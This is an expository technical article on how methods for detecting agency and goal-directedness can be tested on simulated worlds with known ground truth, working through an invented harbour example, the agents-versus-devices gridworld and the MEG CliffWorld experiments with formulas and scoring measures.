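# Testing agency-detection methods on simulated worlds with known ground truth

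## What an agency detector is and what counts as knowing the answer

An agent, in the loose sense that most fields share, is something that acts for the sake of what its actions bring about, such as a mouse looking for food, a firm setting prices to make a profit, or a program playing Go to win. An agency detector is a procedure that takes data from a system, or runs experiments on it, and returns which parts of the system are agents, how agent-like they are, or what goals they pursue. Researchers in machine learning, artificial life and theoretical biology have proposed a fair number of detectors, each of which tests a formal condition called its criterion. The criteria disagree with one another, and for an animal or a company there is no known answer to check them against. For a simulation, the answer is at least partly known, because a person wrote the rules and can look up what went into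 them.

Suppose a harbour simulation runs for 10,000 steps and writes sixteen numbers to a file at every step, and someone then deletes the column headings. In its simplest form, the problem is to work out which columns belong to an agent, whether two columns, such as 3 and 11, belong to the same agent, and what that agent's goal is.

This harbour and all the figures given for it are invented. Its three agents are a tug and two ferries, which each fill four columns (radar reading, rudder angle, load and next planned stop). Its two non-agents are a buoy, which rocks with the waves and fills two columns (height and tilt), and a lighthouse lamp, which turns by clockwork and fills the remaining two (angle and brightness).

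### The basic vocabulary

A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which a system chooses actions from what it observes. The tug's policy might be to steer for the nearest barge on the radar and toss a coin if two are equally near. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) write a policy as a function that takes everything the system has seen and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. They call a system a device if one describes it directly by its mapping from inputs to outputs. The buoy can be described this way, as a mapping from wave height to tilt, without mentioning a goal.

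A utility function represents a goal by giving each outcome a numerical score, such as one point for every barge a tug brings to the quay. Work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, usually calls it a reward function. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) points out that many reward functions fit any finite record of behaviour, including the one that gives zero to everything, since under that function no action is worse than any other.

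An intervention is an experiment that sets a variable, or the rule governing it, from outside and records what changes. Jamming a ferry's rudder at ten degrees for one step sets a variable. Permanently rewiring the rudder so that port means starboard changes a rule, and a ferry that can learn then has a chance to steer differently. Observation cannot replace either kind of intervention. For example, if a ferry's rudder and the lamp swing together, an observer may not be able to tell from the log alone whether the ferry steers by the lamp or both follow the same clock. Stopping the lamp and checking whether the rudder still swings would distinguish the two cases.

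Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable saves in describing another. Suppose a ferry turns to port half the time and to starboard the other half, so that recording each turn takes one bit. If the angle of the lamp determines the turn, a reader who knows the angle needs no further bits, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the angle lets the reader guess either turn correctly three times in four, the mutual information is about 0.19 bits. If the angle and the turn are independent, it is zero. Conditional mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable still saves in describing another when the reader knows a third.

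That leaves the Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes a system's inside statistically independent of its outside:

p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, give an example with seven numbered variables. Variables 2 and 3 influence variable 5, which influences 6 and 7, and variable 4 also influences something that 5 influences. The blanket of 5 is then 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7, and once these are known, variable 1 gives no further information about 5. (Variable 4 is included because two causes of one effect become informative about each other once the effect is known.) Kirchhoff and colleagues also divide a blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. For a ferry, the radar reading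 is sensory, the rudder angle is active, and the load and the planned stop lie inside. This boundary leaks a little, since boarding passengers change the load directly, not through the radar reading. Real boundaries tend to leak, so a detector that works from data has to tolerate a small amount of conditional mutual information between inside and outside.

### Four kinds of criterion

A behavioural criterion counts a system as an agent to the degree that a goal predicts its actions; *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns the accuracy of that prediction into a score. A causal criterion, proposed in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), counts a system as an agent if its policy would change if its actions had different consequences. An information-theoretic criterion measures how information moves through the system. For example, *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos,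 2026) uses empowerment, which is how many bits the system's choice of actions can carry into later states of its surroundings. A boundary-based criterion picks out a part of the world that a Markov blanket separates from the rest.

These definitions disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. Orseau and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, treat it as a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. Kenton and colleagues say that an installed thermostat is not an agent, since it would carry on as before if the heater began to cool the room, but that the thermostat together with the people who designed it is one. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, require that a system's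 own activity change how it transforms its inputs, and they say thermostats don't meet this requirement. The correct answer for a thermostat in a test would therefore depend on the definition used. Boundary-based criteria have the opposite problem of including too much. Kirchhoff and colleagues concede that their formulation covers coupled pendulums, so they distinguish living things by adding the condition that an organism can adjust its own coupling to its environment.

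### Judging a candidate and finding one

"Detecting agents" can refer to two very different tasks. In one, the experimenter specifies that columns 2, 5, 9 and 14 of a table form one system, with column 2 as its input and column 9 as its output, and the detector has to determine whether that system is an agent and what its goal is. In the other, the detector is given only the table.

Much of the formal work addresses judging a system that has already been identified. Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system" with a sequence of inputs and a sequence of outputs. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, describe the same practice in engineering, where the user draws a boundary by hand and then models what crosses it. They complain that even the literature on Markov blankets mostly takes the blanket as given and pays little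 attention to how to discover it in data.

The two tasks differ partly in size. Judging the harbour's five entities takes five verdicts, while finding them means choosing among the 10,480,142,147 ways to sort sixteen columns into groups, and then judging whether each group is an agent. The grouping also changes the question. If a ferry's rudder is grouped with the lamp, the candidate system is a composite whose "goal" nobody wrote and no answer sheet lists. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) treats the boundary as one of four choices on which any verdict of agency depends. The others are the set of causal variables, the principle for what counts as pursuing a goal, and the decision about which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Whoever supplies a candidate system has already chosen the boundary, and often the variables too.

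A good record at judging is therefore weak evidence that a detector can find anything. Conversely, Beck and Ramstead stress that a Markov blanket marks a possible division of a system into two interacting parts "and nothing else", so a method may divide the harbour perfectly without identifying which of the parts are agents.

### What fixes the answer

Ground truth is the answer, fixed independently of the detector, used to score the detector's output. Simulations provide several kinds of ground truth, which answer different questions.

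The most direct kind of ground truth is a policy that somebody programmed. If a tug's code contains a line that scores barges at the quay and a routine that maximises the score, its goal is known. The goal of a trained policy is a little less certain. The designer knows exactly what the training rewarded, but the policy may instead pursue something that merely coincided with that reward during training. A designer's label is the author's statement that an entity is an agent or has a given goal, and it can be no better than the author's own idea of what an agent is.

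A known wiring diagram records which variables feed into which others, but it doesn't record goals. It can be used to determine whether a proposed boundary screens off the inside from the outside, and whether an arrow drawn by a causal method exists.

Cellular automata are grids of cells that switch on and off by a fixed local rule. Hobbyists and researchers have catalogued the shapes that recur in them. With such a catalogue, we can tell where a pattern is and how it moves, but not whether a moving pattern should be called an agent.

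A proof can also establish the answer by showing what a criterion must return in every world of a certain class. Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms are correct under stated assumptions. Running the algorithms on a simulation that satisfies those assumptions then tests whether the code is right more than whether the claim is true.

The last form of ground truth is the experimenter's intuition. Beck and Ramstead ask that a good partition "largely agree with human intuition". *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), a doctoral thesis, suggests that a definition might gain recognition by predicting which simulated systems contain agents, provided the simulations look "convincing enough" to other researchers. This is the weakest form of ground truth because when the detector and human intuition disagree, nothing in the simulation shows which is wrong.

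Some authors doubt that there is an answer to know. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, whether by watching behaviour or by probing a system's internal states. Kagan and colleagues resist the related view that agency depends on the observer's frame, because it would make agency a property of the perspective rather than the system. This disagreement probably matters less for testing detectors than it seems to. The tug's code scores barges however we define "agent", so a detector that reports buoys as the tug's goal is wrong. The doubt is stronger when the known answer is only a label, "agent" or "not an agent", with no mechanism behind it.

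The ground truth also has to be independent of the detector being tested. Huffine, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models for segmentation and classification of cyanobacterial cells*, warn that they made their reference images with one of the methods they compared, which probably biased the scores in its favour. An agency test has the same flaw if its author uses a criterion to label agents and then scores a detector built on that criterion.

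### Scoring a detector

Outlining cells in microscope images is a similar problem, with pixels in place of columns, and the ways of counting errors there also apply here. Work on *nucleAIzer*, a program that outlines cell nuclei, distinguishes four types of error: missing an object, detecting a false one, splitting one true object into several, and merging several into one. An agency detector can make all four. A correct detection is called a hit, and a false detection is a false alarm. Entities included to provoke false alarms are called negative controls, and are known not to be agents. In the harbour, these are the buoy and the lamp.

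Suppose that a detector, given the bare table, returns the following (again, all invented).

| Entity | True answer | Detector's report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tug | agent, 4 columns | agent, the same 4 columns | hit |
| Two ferries | two agents, 4 columns each | one agent, 8 columns | merge |
| Lamp | not an agent, 2 columns | agent, the same 2 columns | false alarm |
| Buoy | not an agent, 2 columns | not an agent, the same 2 columns | correct rejection |

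The detector correctly reports that there are three agents, so a score that compared only the totals would be perfect, yet only one of the three reports is right. One error may arise because the ferries keep the same timetable, so their columns rise and fall together. The other may arise because the lamp changes often and regularly, and a detector that mistakes those changes for choices will attribute control to the lamp that it lacks. Tsiokos deliberately includes a test for this second error, in which an outside schedule appears to have 1 bit of empowerment if the model wrongly treats it as an action, and 0 bits if the model is right.

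One can also score the grouping column by column. The Rand index is the fraction of column pairs that the detector correctly puts together or keeps apart. Sixteen columns make 120 pairs. The detector gets 104 of them right and wrongly joins the other 16, each made up of one column from each ferry, so the index is 0.87. This is high for a result that lost two agents out of three, but shuffling the columns at random among groups of the same sizes would already score 0.63 on average. The adjusted Rand index, which *Extensions of Karger's Algorithm* (2021) describes, corrects for this by setting random grouping to 0 and perfect grouping to 1. The detector's adjusted score is 0.64. Scores built from small elements can still make a result look better than it is. Huffine and colleagues observe that a false line one pixel wide can cut a cell in two while hardly changing the pixel score, so they also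 count errors per object.

Combining the error counts into a single score requires deciding how much each kind of error matters. *Cell Tracking Accuracy Measurement Based on Comparison of Acyclic Oriented Graphs* adds up the numbers of missed, extra and wrongly merged objects, each multiplied by a weight that the user sets. Someone who worries more about overlooking an agent than about false alarms will give misses a larger weight, and two people with different weights can rank the same two detectors in opposite orders.

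Goal error is the distance between the goal a detector reports and the true one. Arora and Doshi favour using the true utility function to score both the true policy and the policy that would be best under the recovered goal, then reporting the gap, which they call the inverse learning error. Comparing the two utility functions number by number is misleading, because doubling every score and adding five doesn't change the best policy. Comparing policies is better, but Arora and Doshi note that two policies may differ in a single situation that happens to decide the whole task.

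The error depends on the environment in which it is measured. Suppose the tug's true goal counts only barges landed at the north quay, but the detector reports a goal that counts barges at either quay. If the south quay was closed for the whole recording, both goals lead to the same behaviour there and the error is zero. With the south quay open, the real tug still lands ten barges a day in the north, while a tug with the recovered goal lands four there and eight in the south. Only the north barges count towards the true score, so the same wrong goal now produces an error of six. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, raise this objection to judging a goal by behaviour in one environment. They propose EPIC, a distance that compares two reward functions directly and ignores differences that never affect which policy is best.

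None of these measures applies to the merged ferries, because the answer sheet lists no goal for an eight-column vessel. Goal error is defined only for hits, so its average will look better for a detector that misses the difficult agents.

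## A triangle in a gridworld judged as agent or device

Newton's laws predict the parabola that a falling stone follows, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the shape of its path. A goal is the better description for the policy network of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, because "it wants to win at Go" is one short sentence and a mechanical description is mostly a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers. Orseau and colleagues start from these examples and present a detector that calculates how well goal-free rules predict what a system did and how well goals predict it. The detector then uses the two results to compute the probability that the system is an agent.

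They tried it in a gridworld, a simulated maze of square cells. A yellow triangle moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step unless a wall blocks it, and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) have fixed positions. The experimenters give the detector the triangle as the candidate system, so the detector only has to judge it.

### Two mixtures and a posterior

A mixture is a weighted average of predictions. The device mixture, M_d, averages over all the devices that the observer considers possible. Each device d gives some probability to the actions y that the system took, given the observations x that it received. The weight w_d expresses how plausible the observer found that device beforehand:

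M_d(y | x) = sum over all devices d of w_d × d(y | x)

The agent mixture, M_g, has one term for each utility function u, where π_u is the policy of a system that pursues u and sometimes makes mistakes:

M_g(y | x) = sum over all utility functions u of w_u × π_u(y | x)

Before the triangle moves, Orseau and colleagues give each mixture a probability of one half. When they apply Bayes' rule, the halves cancel:

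P(agent | path) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

The formula considers only two answers, agent and device, so their probabilities add up to 1 even when neither mixture predicts the path well.

Because the probability of a whole path is tiny, the paper reports its negative natural logarithm, in units called nats. A path with probability 1/e (about 0.37) scores 1 nat, and each further nat divides the probability by e, so a lower score means a better prediction. For comparison, a fair four-sided die gives each move a probability of 1/4, which is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, per step. A description that scores higher than this captures no regularity in the path.

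### The device model and the agent model

A device in this gridworld reacts to the kind of cell in front of it (wall, empty, or one of the four balloons) and its own last move. Six kinds of cell and four last moves make 24 contexts. A deterministic device is a table with one move for each context, so there are 4^24 such tables, or about 2.8 × 10^14. One table in the paper produces a wall-follower, which repeats its last move in the 20 contexts without a wall ahead and makes a quarter turn in the other four.

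The mixture also includes devices that behave randomly. In each context, it averages over every possible set of probabilities for the four moves, all equally weighted. If the triangle has visited a context n times and made the four moves n1, n2, n3 and n4 times, that context multiplies the probability of the path by

3! × n1! × n2! × n3! × n4! / (n + 3)!

This amounts to learning from counts. The first move in a new context has probability 1/4. If the triangle keeps making the same move there, the second has probability 2/5, the third 3/6, and the probability continues to rise towards 1.

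An agent has one of four goals, one for each balloon, with a utility of 1 for reaching it and 0 everywhere else. Later utility counts for less, so the best move from any cell is one that lies on a shortest route. An ordinary planning calculation finds the best moves for each goal in each cell. The agent makes one of them with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks among the remaining moves at random. The observer doesn't know the error rate ε, so π_u averages over all values from 0 to 1. If every cell has a single best move, and k of the T moves on a path were best for goal u, then

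π_u = 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, k) × (1/3)^(T − k)

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of T. A perfect 20-step route has a probability of 1/21 under the right goal, which costs 3.0 nats. Not knowing which of the four goals is the right one adds up to 1.4 nats. The die would cost 27.7. A single mistake on the route adds 4.1 nats, and a cell with two equally good moves adds 0.7.

The error term assumes that mistakes are independent. A triangle with an outdated map might walk ten cells into a closed-off corridor because of one mistaken belief about the maze, but the model would count ten separate mistakes. The paper's general theory allows for an agent that is still learning about its environment, but the gridworld experiment assumes that the agent knows the maze.

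### Six paths

The paper reports the following figures for six paths, one of which it scores twice.

| Path | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 suffice | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
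| Changing goals midway, with the switching prior | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
| The same path without the switching prior | 64.49 | 92.14 | device |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device |

The path to the magenta balloon shows how to turn a row into a posterior. The device mixture gives this path a probability of e^−18.16, or about 1.3 in 100 million. The agent mixture gives it e^−11.31, or about 1.2 in 100,000, which is e^6.85 or roughly 944 times as much. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 944/945, or 0.999. This result depends only on the difference between the two log probabilities, which is 6.85 nats here.

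The circling figure can also be checked by hand. If the circle is a square of four cells, the 25 steps involve four contexts, three visited six times and one seven times, each with the same move every time. The formula gives 1/84 for six visits and 1/120 for seven, for a total of 18.08 nats. The paper's posterior also fits 18.08, so the printed 18.01 is probably a misprint. The wall-following row has a bigger discrepancy. Its two likelihoods differ by 25.46 nats, but the printed posterior implies 17.24. The verdict is the same either way, because even 17.24 nats puts the odds at about 30 million to one.

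A device model predicts both of these paths easily because the triangle always does the same thing in the same context. The agent mixture predicts them badly, and on the circles its loss is higher than the die's, which would be 34.7 nats. Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to say the wall-follower "wants to avoid walls", a goal that isn't among the four. Adding that goal would probably not have helped much. Next to a single wall, three of the four moves avoid it equally well, and in the open all four do, so knowing the goal would do little to predict the triangle's next move.

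The slow route to the blue balloon is a harder case. The triangle wastes 30 steps, yet the detector still puts the probability of a device at about 1 in 100,000. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is difficult to reach, which makes up for the detours. But the agent description has a log loss of 1.09 nats per step on this path, compared with 1.27 for the device description and 1.39 for the die, so the goal leaves most of the movement unpredicted. The posterior is extreme only because the agent description's small advantage over the device description adds up over 66 steps, so a description can have a posterior near 1 and still predict the path poorly.

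The random path shows this most clearly. The paper lists how often the triangle made each move in each context over 99 steps, and these counts reproduce the 141.64 nats. Giving all four moves equal probability at every step would score 137.2 nats, so both mixtures predict the path worse than uniform guessing. The best-fitting error rate for an agent is about 0.6, which is what random movement should produce, because a random mover misses a single best move three times in four and misses both of two equally good moves half the time. Yet the detector gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device, which would look like a fairly confident finding to anyone who saw only that number.

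### Where the right answers come from

All six verdicts look right, if we accept the switching prior for the fifth path. But the triangle has no program that scores balloons. The paper says that the experimenter "can make the triangle follow a sequence of actions". Someone steered it straight to the magenta balloon, and the paper then says it "appears" to be going there as fast as possible. The ground truth is therefore a designer's label, based on the experimenter's own reading of each path. Taken literally, every steered path came from an agent, the person steering, whose goal was to produce a good illustration. That goal isn't among the four either.

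The labels aren't arbitrary, since one can verify that a route is the shortest or that a small table would generate a given circle. The random path is the only one for which the paper states the underlying rule (all four moves are equally likely). That rule works like a die, which counts as a device here, so "device" is the correct answer for the random path, though the detector's answer is least certain there.

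Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, point out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds. Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 random decision problems with ten states and four actions each. They solved half of them for randomly drawn reward functions, used random policies for the other half, and labeled each policy by how they had made it. Orseau and colleagues used six chosen examples, which give no error rates. They could similarly have let a planner with a known goal drive the triangle, then counted hits and false alarms over thousands of paths.

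But if the planner and the devices followed the two models exactly, such a test would mainly check the code, because Bayes' rule gives correct answers when its assumptions hold. We learn more from cases that fit neither model, such as the path with a change of goal.

### How the verdict depends on the goals and devices allowed

On this path the triangle heads toward one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green one. (The first target seems to be blue, although one sentence in the paper says magenta.) Treating the triangle as an agent with a single goal for the whole path doesn't explain this well, because a large part of the route leads the wrong way whichever balloon the observer picks. The agent description takes 92.14 nats and the device description takes 64.49. The odds are then about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device.

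Orseau and colleagues therefore let the agent change its mind. The switching prior, a technique they take from work on data compression, is a mixture over all possible sequences of goals. At step t the agent keeps its current goal with probability t/(t + 1) and switches with probability 1/(t + 1). An agent that never switches during T steps has a probability of

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1)

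so the option to switch costs at most ln(T + 1) nats when nobody needs it. An actual switch at step t costs roughly ln(t + 1) for the change and ln 4 for the choice of the new goal. At step 30 this comes to 4.8 nats. Compared with the die, a new goal saves at most 1.39 nats per step, so it has to predict at least four moves correctly to make up for its cost. This prevents the model from explaining any path whatever by a new goal at every step, and it is why the authors say that a system counts as an agent only as long as its switches are rare.

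With the switching prior, the agent description of the path takes 30.30 nats, and the odds are now about 700 trillion to one in favor of the triangle being an agent. The only change is that the observer now considers it possible for agents to change goals. The path and the device model are the same as before.

This model also recovers the goals step by step. Between steps 3 and 19 it gives magenta a low probability, and this becomes clearer at step 10, when the triangle enters a corridor. It doesn't yet distinguish between the other balloons. After the triangle turns round, the target is uncertain again until the triangle passes the entrance to the middle corridor. The model then confidently identifies green as the target. A sensible observer would reason the same way, because the early part of a route often fits several destinations.

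Orseau and colleagues had a good reason to add the switching prior, since earlier work on how people infer goals had found that people often switch between them. They used it for this path only, and had to replace the average over all error rates with one over 50 fixed values because the full average didn't combine well with the switching prior. They say that the prior makes little difference to the other paths. The bound on its penalty supports this, since even on the 66-step route to the blue balloon it could add at most about 4.2 nats, and the gap there is 11.49. Still, an observer who hadn't thought of switching would have been almost certain of the wrong answer and couldn't have detected the omission from the posterior.

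The choice of devices also matters. The agent model has the whole maze and the triangle's exact position, while the device model has only the cell in front and the last move. Some of the agent description's advantage on the route to the magenta balloon may therefore come from the map rather than the goal. A device that reacted to its position, as if following signposts, would make the comparison fairer, but the paper doesn't include one.

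In theory, one could avoid choosing by admitting every computable device and giving shorter programs more weight. The difficulty, as Orseau and colleagues point out, is that one of these programs is a planner with a goal written into it, which behaves exactly like an agent. However long the behaviour goes on, the device mixture can then never do worse than the agent mixture by more than a fixed amount, set by the length of the planner's description. They suggest also penalising programs for the time they take to run, so that a device that plans gets less weight. But their model doesn't penalise agents for planning, so everything might then start to look like an agent. To compensate, they propose giving complicated goals less weight, for example by counting the length of each goal twice. They don't derive the factor of two, and the experiment doesn't test it, because its four goals have equal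 weight.

If any goal were allowed, the judgement would depend almost entirely on the goals' prior weights. A goal that scores every outcome the same fits any behaviour, but it is harmless here because it makes all four moves equally good and so predicts no better than chance. The problem is goals tailored to the behaviour. A utility function that rewards exactly the moves in the circle makes circling optimal, and only a low prior weight can rule it out. Simon McGregor, a co-author, has since gone further with timorl and Virgo. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they doubt that agents and non-agents can in principle be told apart in this way.

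### Short behaviours and the rock in the pipe

Kenton and colleagues read the method as a compression test, in which a system is an agent if ascribing a goal to it makes its behaviour shorter to describe. The first of their two objections is that this test would miss obvious agents in very simple settings. When a mouse chooses once between left and right, for example, the description of its behaviour is already about as short as it can be, so ascribing a goal can't shorten it.

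The gridworld formulas confirm this. Suppose the four balloons lie in four different directions and the triangle makes one move. The device mixture gives this move a probability of 1/4. The agent mixture gives it a probability of 1/2 if the goal is the balloon it leads to and 1/6 if the goal is any of the other three, which also averages to 1/4. The posterior probability that the triangle is an agent therefore stays at one half. Even if the move were the best one for all four balloons, the posterior would only rise to two thirds. Orseau and colleagues could fairly answer that an observer should be undecided after one move. That is reasonable for someone who can only watch, but it doesn't help when there is only one choice to observe.

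The second objection is that a system can fit a goal by luck. If a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, the goal of stopping the water describes its "behaviour" perfectly. Kenton and colleagues say the method may wrongly classify such a rock as an agent, because it uses only a system's actual behaviour.

Comparing the device and agent descriptions may not be enough to classify a rock correctly, even though a rock is also a very simple device. A similar case in the gridworld shows why. Suppose a triangle can only move straight ahead and happens to start in a long corridor with the blue balloon at the far end, in a maze where this route leads away from the other three balloons. After 25 steps, the device mixture has one context with 25 identical moves, which gives them a negative log-probability of 8.1 nats. The agent mixture treats them as 25 perfect moves towards blue, with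 a negative log-probability of 4.6 nats, including the choice of goal. The detector would report an agent with a probability of 0.97.

That number depends heavily on the weights. If the observer gave half of the device weight to error-free tables, the penalty for "go straight on" would be only about 2 nats, and the probability of an agent would fall to 0.07. If the observer also gave agents the same allowance for error-free behaviour, the probability would return to about 0.5, which seems the most sensible answer for a path that both descriptions fit perfectly.

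Orseau and colleagues can accept all three numbers because they call the question "observer-relative" and say that the probability depends on the observer's biases and background knowledge as well as on the triangle. In their view, someone who knows about rocks should start with a low weight on the hypothesis that a rock wants to stop water, but someone who doesn't could find that goal a useful description without miscalculating. They also regard the match between their verdicts and human judgements as an open question.

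This reply answers the second objection, but it also makes the detector harder to test. If the probability describes the relation between a path and an observer's assumptions, neither disagreement with the experimenter's label nor agreement on six paths shows whether the detector is right. The agent and device descriptions still lead to different predictions. If someone moved the blue balloon into a side passage, a triangle that was heading for it should turn off, while one that only goes straight on would continue to the end of the corridor. Kenton and colleagues base their criterion on experiments of this kind, and the rock doesn't count as an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

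## A cliff gridworld and the measurement of goal-directedness

The probability that the triangle is an agent depends on which devices the observer considers possible. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, a paper by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, avoids this dependence by comparing goal-based predictions with uniform guessing, which gives every action the same probability, instead of with a mixture of devices. Its score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the number of nats by which the best goal-based prediction of a system's actions beats uniform guessing. MEG is a matter of degree and has no threshold separating agents from non-agents. The experimenter still has to supply the candidate system and specify which of its variables are decisions.

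### From a goal to a prediction

A utility function alone doesn't determine how often a system makes mistakes. A sleepy mouse may want cheese as much as an alert one and still find it less often. MacDermott and colleagues therefore allow for every level of competence. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that they assume nothing about the system except how well it does. In a gridworld, where the next position depends only on the current position and the move, all these maximum-entropy policies have the same form. They choose action a in state s with a probability proportional to

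exp(β × Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the same partly random policy. β represents rationality. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, at a very high β the policy nearly always takes the best action, and at a negative β it favours the worst.

If m_β is the maximum-entropy policy with rationality β, and n is the number of available actions, the MEG of a policy π for a known utility function U is

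MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ sum over steps of ( ln m_β(a | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

where E_π is the average over everything that a system with policy π would do. If the utility function is unknown, the experimenter chooses a class C of candidates and takes the highest score that any of them achieves:

MEG_C(π) = max over U in C of MEG_U(π)

Suppose a system chooses once between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0, and picks the better one 90% of the time. The model policy picks it with probability e^β/(1 + e^β), which equals 0.9 when β is ln 9, or about 2.2. The average log probability of the system's choice is then 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325. For uniform guessing it is ln 0.5 = −0.693, and the score is the difference, 0.37 nats. A system that always picks the better option scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

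A system that picks the worse option 90% of the time also scores 0.37, with β at −2.2. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is as unlikely to be accidental as consistent success, though they mention that one could make such scores negative. Fitting β also means that the score doesn't depend on the units of utility. With β fixed at 1, a mouse that always finds the cheese would look more goal-directed if the cheese were worth 2 points instead of 1.

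Kenton and colleagues' counterexample to compression tests is a mouse that chooses only once. If it always goes to the cheese, it gets the full 0.69 nats here, because the definition uses the whole policy, including what the mouse would do if the cheese were on the other side. A single recorded move can't distinguish this mouse from one that tosses a coin, which would also score 0.69 because β is free to fit whatever the mouse did. MacDermott and colleagues say that an average over recorded runs gives an unbiased estimate of the score. This holds if the model policy is chosen in advance, but picking the best β afterwards pushes the estimate up. Over ten moves, the coin-tossing mouse would score about 0.05 nats on average instead of 0. Their experiments avoid this problem by using exact policies.

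### Goals and mistakes in CliffWorld

CliffWorld is a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner, the goal is in the top right corner, and the top row between them is a cliff. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of carrying the system one square further up than its move would take it. The system gains 10 points for each step on the goal, loses 10 for each step on the cliff, and loses 1 for each step elsewhere.

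MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies from this reward, so they knew which goal had produced each policy. They scored each policy using the true reward as the utility function, and again using a small neural network to search for the utility function over squares that best predicted the policy. Both scores require running other policies in the same world, so they can't be computed from a recording of behaviour alone.

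One experiment varied how often the policy made mistakes. An ε-greedy policy moves at random in a fraction ε of steps and takes the best move in the rest. As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.8, the score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.001 nats, and the score from the search fell from 26.1 to 0.10. At 0.9, the score for the true reward rose slightly, to 0.008. This could be a numerical error, or the policy may have done a little worse than uniform guessing, which counts as goal-directed because the score is unsigned.

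In the other experiment the policies were always optimal, but the goal grew from one square to four along the top row and the last column.

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward (nats) | Best score found by the search (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

These scores are totals for a whole episode. With four possible moves, each step can contribute at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, so a score of 37.8 requires at least 28 steps.

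These results mainly check the code. The decline with more mistakes follows from the definition. MacDermott and colleagues show that the slope of the score with respect to β is the system's average utility minus the model policy's average utility. The score is zero at β = 0 for every system, so the system affects the score only through its average utility. A policy with lower average utility must therefore score lower, as long as it still beats uniform guessing. The search also had to end near zero, because no model can predict an almost random policy much better than uniform guessing does.

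The effect of a larger goal was harder to predict. For an optimal policy, the score depends on how random the policy can be while staying optimal. If two of the four moves are tied for best at every step, the score is 0.69 nats per step, instead of 1.39 with a single best move. A larger goal usually creates more such ties, but it can also change which routes are best, so the definition doesn't guarantee that the score will fall. MacDermott and colleagues write that goal-directedness "decreased as the task became easier", but in their table it decreases only up to a goal of three squares. The rise from 16.8 to 18.9 isn't noise, because the calculation has no random element.

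The search could have failed outright. With one goal square, it found a score of 34.3, about 3.5 nats below the true reward's 37.8, although the network should be able to represent that reward. This illustrates the paper's caveat that the search gives only a lower bound. With four goal squares, the optimal policy keeps going to the nearest ones, so a utility function that rewards only those predicts it well. If the policy had spread its visits over all four, the search would probably have scored lower.

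CliffWorld has no negative control apart from the nearly random policies. A device that walks in circles would have been a harder test. Suppose it circles a block of four squares in open space, and the search tries a utility function that rewards all four equally. From each square, two moves stay in the block and two leave it, so this goal halves the number of plausible moves and the device scores about 0.69 nats per step. Over 25 steps it would score about 17 nats, nearly as much as the optimal policy for a goal of four squares. It would score higher still for a goal tailored to the circling moves themselves. This is why MacDermott and colleagues advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces.

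### Why a planted goal may not come back

With four goal squares, the utility function that the search found predicts the policy better than the true reward does by 16.5 nats, making a typical episode about 15 million times as probable. Anyone who used the search to infer the policy's goal would therefore conclude with great confidence that it was to reach the nearest squares, which was not the planted goal. The policy is a table of moves that does not record the reward that produced it.

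The gap is even larger for a policy that moves at random in one step out of ten. The true reward scores 2.4 nats, and the search reaches 26.1. This is likely because the model assumes a maximum-entropy policy, which makes a mistake less often the more reward it would lose. An ε-greedy policy is just as likely to make a mistake at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else, so a utility function with a smaller penalty for the cliff fits it better than the true reward does. Orseau and colleagues' agent model, which assumes ε-greedy mistakes, would not have this problem.

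MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an action can affect a target only through some intermediate variables, the score for the intermediates is at least as high as the score for the target. A mouse that gets cheese by reaching a particular square therefore appears at least as goal-directed towards the square as towards the cheese, so the score can't determine which is the mouse's final goal.

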